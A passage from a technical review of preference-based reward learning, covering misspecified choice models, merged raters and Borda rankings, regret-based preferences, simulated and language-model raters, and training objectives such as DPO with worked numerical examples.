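0.1 · (0.27 − σ(0.1w)) + 0.1 · (0.73 − σ(0.1w)) + 0.2 · (0.5 − σ(0.2w)) = 0

At w = 0, every predicted share is 0.5, so the first term is −0.023, the second is +0.023 and the third is zero. The terms sum to zero, and no other value of w solves the equation. The learner's estimate is therefore w = 0, which implies that the rater is indifferent to error, although the true weight is 10.

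The estimate also depends on which pairs the designer shows. A learner shown only B and C would correctly estimate w = 10, because these images are equally sharp. A learner shown only A and B would estimate w = −10, which would imply that the rater likes error. If the pair A and B came up twice as often as each of the other pairs, the estimate would be about −1.3.

Adding sharpness to the model solves both problems. The score is now −w × error + v × sharpness. B and C differ only in error, so their score difference is 0.1w. This must equal ln(0.73/0.27), which rounds to 1, so w = 10. A and C are tied, so 0.2w − v = 0 and v = 2. These weights also fit the remaining pair, A and B, whose score difference is v − 0.1w = 1, which gives the observed 0.73. The learner gets the same weights from any mix of pairs that lets it separate the two features.

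A designer who has not thought of sharpness can still notice that the error-only model is missing something. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as tossing a coin. A model that gives each image its own score, without using any features, reaches 0.619, so the choices contain information that error does not capture.

### The distribution behind the scores

A model that gives each image its own score recovers this rater's −1, 0 and −1, up to a constant, as the theorem by Dumoulin and colleagues guarantees. They interpret such scores as a probability distribution, the rater's implicit preference distribution:

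p*(x) = exp(r(x)) / Σ exp(r)

In the example, it gives B a probability of 58% and A and C 21% each. A designer could generate outputs directly from this distribution, and the system would produce B 58% of the time, whereas a system trained only to maximise the score would always produce B.

What a method recovers can depend on how raters choose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, while keeping it close to the model it started from. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, Dumoulin and colleagues show that DPO leads to

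p(x) ∝ p_start(x) · p*(x)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the pull towards the starting model. Suppose β is 1 and the starting model produces A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. The trained model then produces A 45% of the time and B 40%, although the rater prefers B to A. DPO would recover p* itself if raters judged how much an answer improves on what the starting model would be expected to write.

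People probably don't choose between texts using an implicit probability distribution over whole sentences. Each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1, so any particular long sentence is very improbable. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a language model on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens (words or parts of words) and used it as a simulated rater. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, it preferred short sentences to long ones 97% of the time, even though it had learned only from long ones. When they divided each sentence's log-probability by its length, it preferred the short sentences 5% of the time.

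### Two raters treated as one

Another wrong assumption is that all comparisons come from one person, as with the two coffee drinkers whose merged records led a reward model to favour lukewarm coffee. Suppose the first customer almost always picks iced coffee over lukewarm and lukewarm over hot, and the second does the reverse. If each customer makes half of the comparisons for every pair, each option wins half the time. The reward model then gives all three coffees the same score, and a system that samples from the implicit distribution serves lukewarm coffee a third of the time. If the records instead came from a single customer who liked both iced and hot coffee, lukewarm would lose nearly every comparison.

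Dumoulin and colleagues found the same effect in a language model. One simulated rater had learned from sentences of up to 20 tokens and another from sentences of 30 to 50. The researchers drew 32,768 pairs of sentences from a general model and built two datasets:

- In the first, one of the two raters, picked at random, judged each pair.
- In the second, a single rater who liked both short and long sentences judged every pair.

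After training on the first dataset, the model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did. After training on the second, it mostly wrote short and long ones. Both datasets used the length-corrected rule, so the difference came from merging two raters into one.

Recording who made each choice would let the model learn each person's preferences separately. Without these records, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers by having the model infer which rater made each choice. This method requires knowing the number of groups in advance, and it did not work for the sentences.

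### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to preference data with hidden context ranks options by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. Hidden context is anything that influences choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, their instructions or a passing error of judgement. An option's Borda count is its average chance of winning against an option picked at random, counting a comparison with itself as one half. The proof assumes that all pairs come up equally often and that the model can give each option any score.

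One of their numerical cases can be restated as three groups of raters who attach different values to options X, Y and Z.

| Share of raters | Value of X | Value of Y | Value of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

X beats Y in 60% of comparisons and Z in 60%, and Y beats Z in 90%. The Borda counts are

X: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57

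Y: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60

Z: (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.33

The reward model therefore ranks Y first, although X has the highest average value and wins against each of the others. Y's fitted Bradley–Terry score is about 0.15 higher than X's, so the model predicts that Y beats X in 54% of comparisons, when Y actually loses 60% of them. Because the model gives Y a single score, Y's easy wins over Z also raise its predicted win rate against X.

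Without Z, the reward model would rank X first. The order of two options can thus depend on what else is in the dataset. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other head to head, as X does, a Condorcet winner, and it is well known that the Borda rule can fail to choose one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that, unlike the fixed list of candidates in an election, a language model's possible outputs are practically endless and change during training.

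Raters may also have a reason to lie. If the 60% who like X falsely chose Z over Y, Y would win only 30% of its comparisons with Z. Its Borda count would drop to 0.40 and X would come first.

Comparisons alone don't always contain enough information to rank options by average value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two options, one of which is worth 0 to everybody. The other might be worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest, an average of 1, or it might be worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Raters split evenly in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from the comparisons which option is better on average. In their example of a college-admissions chatbot, most users are well off and prefer answers that leave out a grant for poorer students. Their choices outweigh those of the few who badly need the information.

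The fitted order matches the average values when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every option. Ordinary careless mistakes may roughly meet this condition, but a lasting split between groups of raters usually doesn't.

### Learning a range instead of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of values to each option. In one version, the model learns an average m and a spread s for each option and predicts

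P(X over Y) = Φ((m(X) − m(Y)) / √(s(X)² + s(Y)²))

This is Thurstone's model with a separate spread for each option. A large spread suggests that something outside the input affects how people judge that option.

The researchers tested the idea on conversations that raters had judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness, without telling the model which standard applied. The original prompts mostly gave away the standard, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard, which made the conflict stronger than it had been. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in value for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The drop in the combined data correctly indicated the hidden context.

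The researchers then tested reward models on safe and harmful answers to 187 jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. A model that learned a range of scores for each answer did so 13.4% of the time when the researchers ranked answers by the pessimistic end of the range. Its accuracy on ordinary questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. But when they ranked answers by the average of the range, it put the harmful answer first 32.1% of the time. The improvement came from treating disagreement as a warning, which a designer may not want where people just have different tastes.

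### Judging outcomes or decisions

Choices between clips of behaviour, like those Christiano and colleagues collected, raise a further question. Most learners assume that a clip's score is its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. Their measure is regret, the amount by which a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, it is

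regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the most reward that someone could still collect from that point on. The probability of choosing the first clip is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal in a corridor, and every step costs 1. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The best possible return from the start is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices favour the first clip, which seems much more realistic.

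Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple grid world, and regret predicted them better than partial return did. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. They prove that unlimited choices based on regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Partial return does not guarantee this, for example when routes can differ in length. Adding a constant to every step's reward does not affect choices between clips of equal length, but it can change whether a short or a long route is best.

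The regret model assumes that people recognise good decisions, but they are less likely to do so when they know little about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the designer presents the question. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) follows up on this idea by trying to bring people's choices closer to the model the learner assumes.

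*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains that if people choose by regret and the learner assumes partial return, the learner mistakes the optimal advantage for the reward. The optimal advantage of an action is how far it falls short of the best action available. In the corridor, this is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away, whereas the true reward is −1 for both. The robot behaves correctly as long as the corridor stays the same. But suppose someone opens a second exit two steps behind it. The true reward totals −2 for going back and −5 for going forward, so the robot should turn around. The learned score totals −4 for going back and 0 for going forward, so the robot ignores the shortcut.

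The two models make the same predictions when actions have predictable results and both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions, so the difference between the models matters more for robots and unfinished work than for single chatbot answers.

### How much a wrong model matters

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so designers need to know whether small mistakes in the model have small effects. In the three-reconstruction example, their effects are small. The table shows what the error-only learner recovers as the rater's weight on sharpness varies and the true weight on error stays at 10.

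| Rater's weight on sharpness | Agreement with the error-minimiser | Fitted weight on error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 72% | 7.5 |
| 1 | 65% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 37% | −4.3 |

A rater who cares slightly about sharpness shifts the estimate slightly. The estimate has the wrong sign only when sharpness dominates.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied this question for demonstrations, in which a learner infers the reward from what a person does. They first prove that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the assumed model is very close to the person's true behaviour. One can construct such a person for any required degree of closeness and any set of recorded actions, by changing the person's behaviour only at those actions.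 In one example, a person whose reward parameter is below 0.001 is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to act within a narrow band around the one recorded action. The learner's model omits this, so the learner treats the action as evidence of a different parameter.

Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at precisely the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues therefore add a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once a rising reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Under this condition,

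expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assumed behaviour is from the true behaviour, and c is a constant that is larger when the condition holds more strongly. Halving D halves the upper limit on the squared error. A Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features also satisfies the condition if the weights are bounded and the options differ, which is why the estimates in the table change gradually.

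The limit's predictions held for simulated people in grid mazes and a moon-landing game. Some of these simulated people underestimated the role of chance, some cared too little about the future, and others were still learning to play. The researchers also recorded ten real players and trained a program to imitate them as a group. The learner's estimate of the reward improved as its assumed model came closer to this program. This is encouraging, but pooling the players removed any differences between them, and such differences cause the problem in the coffee example.

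In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases and measured the learner's log loss, −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward. When the simulated people had a systematic bias but the learner made the usual assumption that they were rational apart from random slips, the result could be worse than ignoring their behaviour altogether. A learner that considers four rewards equally likely has a loss of 1.39. If misleading evidence leads it to give the true reward a probability of only 1%, the loss is 4.6.

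The two papers are compatible because the limit from Hong and colleagues is reassuring only if the assumed model is close to how people actually choose, and a model that ignores a strong bias is far from it. Chan and colleagues also found that the learner often did much better once it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. In the reconstruction example, this would mean including sharpness with an inaccurate weight.

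One study found that biased people can reveal more about their goals than rational ones, if the learner models the bias correctly. In one simulation, a driver who planned well ahead merged into traffic similarly under all four possible rewards, so the learner's loss was 1.38, barely better than guessing. A short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake, but only if the reward put enough weight on speed. This reduced the loss to 0.69, equivalent to narrowing four possibilities to two. Random slips can also help, because their frequency indicates how much the options differ in value. The study used only simulated people, whose biases the researchers could specify exactly.

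Biases also tend to persist. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who takes the longer route to work four days in a row. A model that treats each departure from the best choice as an independent slip still predicts the shorter route on the fifth day. Their alternative assigns probabilities to whole patterns of behaviour, so it learns the habit. In a cooking game, it predicted people's actions much better than the independent-slip model. However, the goal of the game was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave inferring unknown goals to later work.

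People may also change while giving feedback, for instance because they are still learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person whose average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero, and an observer who sees only that person's actions. They prove that the observer can find the best action, for example by copying the person's latest one, but cannot in general recover how much the person values the alternatives.

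### What two-way choices can identify

When raters disagree about a pair, a designer has to decide whether to average their answers, serve people differently or ask a better question. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two options don't provide enough information to decide. Such choices identify only the overall balance between the options, not how much of the disagreement is lasting or how many raters have no preference and pick one because they have to.

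Suppose 75% of the answers favour X over Y. At least three kinds of population could have produced this result.

| Raters | Two people disagree | One person gives a different answer the second time | Decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers and picks X 75% of the time | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 75% always pick X and 25% always pick Y | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Half always pick X and half have no preference and guess | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |

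In the first case, averaging is reasonable. In the second, the designer may want to serve the two groups differently. In the third, nobody prefers Y, and the designer might look for a question that more raters can answer.

Asking the same people again distinguishes lasting disagreement from wavering. If the answers count as +1 and −1, the lasting disagreement τ is the variance between raters' average answers, and

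τ / 2 = (disagreement between people) − (disagreement within one person)

This gives τ = 0, 0.75 and 0.25 for the three populations. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. In general, a designer needs to measure both the lasting disagreement and the share of raters without a preference to learn the balance.

The method's guarantee requires a lot of data. In their simulations, Saravanan and colleagues set thresholds of 0.15 for τ and for the share without a preference, and the simulated values were at least 0.13 from them. For a single pair and a 5% risk of error, their formula then requires about 9,000 repeated judgements and 36,000 single ones. The simulations used far fewer, but they followed the theory's assumptions exactly, including the assumption that a person's second answer does not depend on the first. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it would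 make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. An abstention can also mean that the options are equally good, impossible to compare or not worth the effort.

Some pairs are also harder to compare than others. If 60% of raters pick X, they may have a slight preference in an easy comparison or a strong one in a hard comparison. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) shows that choices between two options cannot uniquely identify this difficulty without further assumptions, but that closed loops of comparisons can narrow the range of possible difficulties. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each 60% of the time. If all three pairs were equally difficult, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that X beats Z 69% of the time, because the two score differences add up. Within that model, the observed 60% means that X and Z are harder to compare than either of the other pairs.

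A designer can also learn more by adding a third option. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes a model of choice in which a person's preference between two options can be inferred only by comparing choices from pairs with choices from sets of three. The rater in the reconstruction example picks B 2.7 times as often as A when only these two are available. Under the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets, this ratio should stay the same when C is added. If C drew choices mainly from B, perhaps because both are sharp, the ratio would fall, and the designer would have evidence that the assumed choice model is wrong.

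## What tests with simulated raters can and cannot show

Researchers need real people's choices to find out whether a choice model is wrong, but they often test reward-learning methods on simulated raters, which are programs that answer comparisons by a fixed rule. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, cite a review by two of them of preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024. Researchers had tested fewer than half of these algorithms with people other than themselves.

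### Why researchers use programs

Researchers simulate raters mainly because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. That is affordable for one training run, but a fair comparison of algorithms needs hundreds. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested five algorithms at five error rates, with ten runs of each. This took at least 2.5 million comparisons for a single task, in which a robot arm presses a button. At the same rate, people would have needed about 2,500 hours. For physical robots, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that early training with synthetic feedback allows numbers of trials that would be difficult or impossible to collect from users.

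A simulated rater also lets researchers test every algorithm with the same rater, whose reward function is known. They can therefore measure how much reward a trained system earns under that function. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *B-Pref* that researchers cannot do this with human raters, because they have no access to a person's true reward function.

Simulated raters are a good check of the fitting procedure because their true preferences are known. *From Weights to Words* (2026) ran 50 synthetic participants through the same procedure as its human participants. The synthetic participants' choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the fitting procedure also assumes. A test like this can show whether the fitting procedure recovers preferences when that assumption holds, but not whether real people choose that way.

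### Human and synthetic labels in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play video games in three ways: on the true reward, on comparisons answered by a program that always picked the clip with more reward, and on comparisons answered by people. They scored all the agents by the true reward.

On eight robot tasks, training with 700 synthetic labels worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, and training with 1,400 worked slightly better than the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave higher scores to behaviour that usually leads to reward later, which makes a task easier to learn. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, a robot with several legs, where human labels did clearly better. Raters had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The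 true reward included a similar bonus, but it helped less.

On seven Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more human labels were needed: raters made errors, different contractors judged inconsistently, and their uneven pace concentrated the labels in narrow parts of the game. In Qbert, the system trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because clips of under two seconds are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human labels worked better than training on the true reward. A system that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns the true reward for passing, whereas people gave credit for any progress towards it.

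The human results are less certain than the synthetic ones because they come from a single run per task, while the other curves average three or five runs. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers supplied the labels. The researchers also brought the raters' criterion close to the reward by removing penalties for large torques, which raters could not see, and by telling raters what to look for. For Hopper, a jumping robot, they told raters to judge movement to the right first and to use height as the tiebreaker. The results therefore show that people can largely replace the simulated rater when they know what it rewards. They are less informative about tasks in which raters use their own criteria, and a score based on the true reward would not count any improvement that only the raters wanted.

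### Six simulated raters

Lee and colleagues considered a perfect rater unrealistic, so their benchmark, B-Pref, also includes five imperfect ones. All six have access to the true reward at every step of a clip. Suppose clip A earns rewards of 6, 0 and 0 over three steps, and clip B earns 0, 0 and 5.

| Rater | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the higher total | A |
| Stoc | Follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 | A, 73% of the time |
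| Mistake | Picks the higher total, then reverses 10% of answers | A, 90% of the time |
| Myopic | Multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each step before the end | B, by 5 to 4.86 |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals are close | A tie, if the threshold is above 1 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are low | None, if the threshold is above 6 |

The Myopic rater is more short-sighted in longer clips. In the benchmark's walking tasks, a clip has 50 steps and the last ten carry 65% of the weight. The thresholds for Equal and Skip are a tenth of what the system currently earns in an average clip, so they rise as it improves.

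Stoc and Mistake make random errors, while Equal and Skip only decline to choose between the two options in certain pairs. Myopic is the only one that diverges systematically from the total reward. None of the five takes into account anything that the reward function leaves out, such as whether a movement looks smooth.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms on four tasks. PrefPPO is an updated version of the 2017 method, and PEBBLE adds a period of exploration before the first comparison and reuses old experience. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well with Oracle, Equal and Skip, but often did badly with the two raters that make random errors. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, Equal and Skip gave better results than Oracle. One possible reason is that Oracle names a clear winner even when two clips are almost equally good, which exaggerates the difference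 between them.

Cheng and colleagues later used four of these raters to compare PEBBLE with two newer algorithms, MRN and their own RIME. On the same task with a four-legged robot, the best algorithm depended on the rater.

| Algorithm | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | **776** | 623 |
| MRN | **683** | 667 | 653 | 526 |
| RIME | 678 | **784** | 756 | **688** |

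These changes in ranking could be due to chance, because each figure is an average of only five runs and the standard deviations range from 33 to 298. On an easier walking task, RIME came first with all four raters. But a researcher who used only Oracle on the four-legged robot task would have reported MRN as the best method.

Replacing scripted raters with people can also change the results. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one baseline algorithm did much worse with a scripted rater than with people, while two others did about as well with either. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that scores with human and scripted labels were within two points of each other on four robot-arm tasks, but on one walking task the score fell from 108 with scripted labels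 to 91 with human ones.

People and a simulated rater can give different ratings and still produce systems with similar final scores. The eight participants in the study by Kharyal and colleagues rated single clips, and they often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same reward, which the simulated rater never did. Systems trained on their ratings still performed almost as well as those trained on simulated ratings. In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that labels from crowdworkers gave results competitive with carefully designed rewards, although they cite an earlier study in which human and synthetic labels often disagreed.

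### Why tolerance of noise is not enough

Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but systematic divergence from the stated objective does not. In tests by Cheng and colleagues with 30% random errors, doubling the number of comparisons raised RIME's success rate at pressing the button from 39% to 80%. More comparisons would not help in this way if raters consistently applied a second criterion. Neither the simulated raters in these tests nor the simulated retinal patients did so.

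A method designed to resist noise may even remove the evidence of a second criterion. RIME discards labels that differ too much from the reward model's current prediction, and reverses a label if the model gave that answer a probability below 1 in 1,000. This works well for accidental errors. But suppose raters usually prefer the faster robot, except in the few clips where it drags a leg. Once the reward model has learned to favour speed, those exceptions look like errors, and the filter could discard or reverse them.

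Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested RIME with errors that depended on the clips. In one version, the simulated rater reversed its answers on the pairs the reward model was least certain about. With 30% of labels wrong, a running robot scored 182 points, compared with 473 when the errors were random. In another version, the rater erred on pairs of similar clips. With 40% of labels wrong, a walking robot scored 360 points, compared with 120 when the errors were random. Li and colleagues explain that confusing two similar clips does little harm because their rewards are usually similar too. A test with random errors can therefore greatly underestimate or overestimate the harm done by a given share of wrong labels.

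They also compared RIME with three algorithms that have no special defence against noise. RIME came first in 6% of the settings for the running robot, 37% for the walking robot and 44% for the four-legged one. If all four algorithms were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so only the running robot result is bad for RIME.

Real people's disagreements with a reward function may also be less random than simulated ones. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers differed from those given by an expert-written reward function, yet the robot learned to do repeated backflips from only 100 comparisons. This would be surprising if the disagreements were random, because with 500 comparisons and 30% random errors, RIME scored only 493 points on a walking task, about half its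 score with 10% errors. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the students may have disagreed with the reward function mostly on pairs that mattered little, or may have consistently applied a different standard. Cheng and colleagues say that the difference between human errors and B-Pref's simulated ones needs further study.

### Language models as raters

A newer kind of simulated rater learns its criterion from people. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The model scores two answers and picks one with the probability given by the Bradley–Terry model. Such a rater can respond to tone or clarity without anyone having to write a formula for them. But it gives each answer a single score, so tests with it cannot show what happens when raters belong to groups with opposite tastes, or when their choices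 depend on the set of options.

Researchers also ask general language models to judge answers directly. How well these judges match people depends on the task. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat in a 2023 study. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that people in that study agreed with each other 81% of the time when neither declared a tie. Agreement was similar for conversations with dementia patients in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where labels derived from a language model's scores matched the human majority in 81% of 400 comparisons, with ties as a third option.

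*RLHS* (2025) reports perfect agreement between a language model and human majorities on a simpler question. People talked to chatbots from two online shops and said which shop they preferred. The model matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. With so few scenarios, the result is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%.

Judges did much worse at grading documents in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). On an index where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, pairs of people reached only 0.21, and the model scored −0.40 and −0.21 against the two raters. It also gave higher marks than people did, by 4.2 points on one task and 5.5 on the other. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a better result for business advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model was usually within one point of the average of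 16 experts, but this closeness was easy to achieve because the model and the experts both gave nearly everything high marks. The experts' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.16 on average.

Li and colleagues compared models' choices between images with a known reward instead of with people's choices. The largest of three models made errors in 0.8% of comparisons when the task was balancing a pole, but in 30% when a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal. The smallest model was wrong in 46% of comparisons on the pole task, but the system still learned something from its choices because most of its errors were between similar images. Training failed when the same share of errors was random. Some of the models' errors resembled ones that people might make, such as overlooking a ball almost hidden by the goal.

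People and models may also find some of the same text comparisons difficult. *JudgeProfile* (2026) had seven people judge 23 pairs of answers, 21 of which the researchers had chosen because models disagreed about them. Agreement between people ranged from 40% to 100% across pairs. Because the researchers selected the pairs, these figures do not show how common such disagreements are.

Other biases are more specific to models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites evidence that the order of the answers affects models' choices and that models favour their own writing, perhaps because it is familiar. French visitors comparing chatbots, by contrast, showed no overall preference for the first answer. Models may also overrate some writers' work more than others'. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), a model judge's ratings exceeded human ratings by 0.33 points for work made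 with GPT models and by 0.15 for work made with Claude models, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different errors. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot answers, pairs of models gave the same answer about 70% of the time, and a majority vote of eight models predicted human choices less well than a single small model trained on human preferences. Models that agree with each other therefore still need to be compared with people. Lambert notes that academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, yet leading AI companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

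### A more informative test

A better test would combine a simulated second criterion with a small human sample. For a system that reconstructs images, it could work like this:

1. Build two simulated raters that agree with the pixel error equally often, for example on 70% of pairs. One makes random errors. The other also likes sharpness and makes no random errors.
2. Train the system with each rater, and measure the result by that rater's own criterion as well as by pixel error. Repeat this with a learner that cannot detect sharpness.
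3. Pick 200 pairs at random and have at least two people judge each one, without seeing each other's answers or the program's. Show some pairs to the same person twice.
4. On these pairs, compare how often two people agree with how often a person agrees with each simulated rater.

The first two steps show whether the learner can handle a consistent second criterion or only random errors. The human sample shows whether either simulated rater is realistic. If two people agree 75% of the time and a person agrees with the program 74% of the time, the program matches a person about as well as another person does. If agreement with the program is only 55%, people share a criterion that the program lacks. If both rates are 55%, people may be guessing or may want different things, and the repeated pairs help to distinguish these cases. With 200 pairs, the margin of error around an agreement rate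 of 70% is about 6 percentage points, small enough to detect a large gap but not a small one.

Researchers already use parts of this design. *Tiny Moves* (2026) gave two experts, working independently, the same prompt as a language model, to compare the experts' agreement with each other and with the model. *EditReward* (2025) treats the correlation between people as a practical upper bound for a judge of edited images. This bound is not strict, because a program can match people more often than they match each other, as some image metrics do. Researchers should therefore also check whether the program is undecided on the pairs that divide people.

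If the simulated rater does not predict people's choices well enough, the pairs on which it disagrees with them may reveal a feature it lacks, such as brightness or legibility. Researchers can add that feature, check the revised rater on new human comparisons and then rerun the large simulations. In the retinal experiment, each participant had different simulated phosphenes, so the 50% agreement with the simulated patient could not be compared with agreement between people. Researchers could measure agreement between people by assigning the same phosphenes to several participants and showing them the same pairs of images.

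## Training on human preferences in place of the proxy

When human comparisons show that a proxy objective misses something, a designer can also use them to train the system. The designer can fit a perceptual metric and use it as the loss, fit a reward model and train the system to score highly on it, or tune the system directly on pairs of chosen and rejected outputs without a separate model. Most versions keep the old proxy in some form, because a system trained only on a learned score can produce images very different from the one it was supposed to restore.

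### Three training objectives

A perceptual metric compares an output with a target, so a designer can simply add it to the pixel error. In super-resolution, where a program enlarges a photograph and fills in the missing detail, a common loss is

loss = λ₁ · |x − x̂| + λ₂ · d(x, x̂) + λ₃ · D(x̂)

Here x is the target and x̂ is the output. The first term is the old proxy, here the absolute pixel error. The second is the perceptual metric, and the third is a penalty from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the program's outputs from real photographs. *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, by Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues who introduced LPIPS), builds on a loss of this kind. The retinal encoder's loss also combined pixel error with a perceptual term.

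A reward model can score an output without a target. The designer then maximises the score minus a weighted distortion term:

objective = r(x̂) − λ · distortion(x, x̂)

Language models have no pixels to compare, so the usual penalty is for departing from the model that training started with:

objective = r(y) − β · ln(p(y) / p_start(y))

If the trained model writes an answer ten times as often as the starting model did, that answer loses 2.3β points. The starting model learned to imitate human writing, so this penalty indirectly preserves the older objective of predicting text.

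Reward models are most useful where no target exists. A virtual try-on program produces an image of a shopper wearing a garment from a shop's website, and usually nobody has a real photograph of that person in that garment. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (Hirakawa, Wada and colleagues, 2026) fits a quality score to 431,800 human ratings of such images. The loss combines the ratings with a pairwise term inspired by the Bradley–Terry model, since comparisons tend to be more consistent than ratings.

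These ratings are 38% of those collected. The researchers removed people who failed simple checks, nearly always gave the same answer, or often disagreed with the majority. They then dropped whole questionnaires with low agreement. This filtering excludes careless raters, but probably also some careful ones with unusual standards, so the remaining data may overstate how much people agree.

The third approach is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

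loss = −ln σ(β · ln(p(chosen) / p_start(chosen)) − β · ln(p(rejected) / p_start(rejected)))

This is the ordinary reward-model loss, with the change in an output's log-probability in place of its score. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen output and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. It falls by the same amount if the chosen output becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, so both can lose probability to outputs that no rater has seen. The loss does not include pixel error, so a designer who wants a restoration to stay faithful has to add a separate term.

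### What a distortion term protects

Consider again the three restorations of a medicine label that reads 3 mg. Suppose raters' choices give the blurred image A a score of 0, the crisp but wrong 8 in image B a score of 2, and the ugly but correct image C a score of −1. Their MSEs are 0.010, 0.015 and 0.200. With the objective "score minus λ times MSE", the results are:

| Weight λ | A, blurred | B, wrong digit | C, correct digit | Selected |
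|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | B |
| 100 | −1 | 0.5 | −21 | B |
| 500 | −5 | −5.5 | −101 | A |

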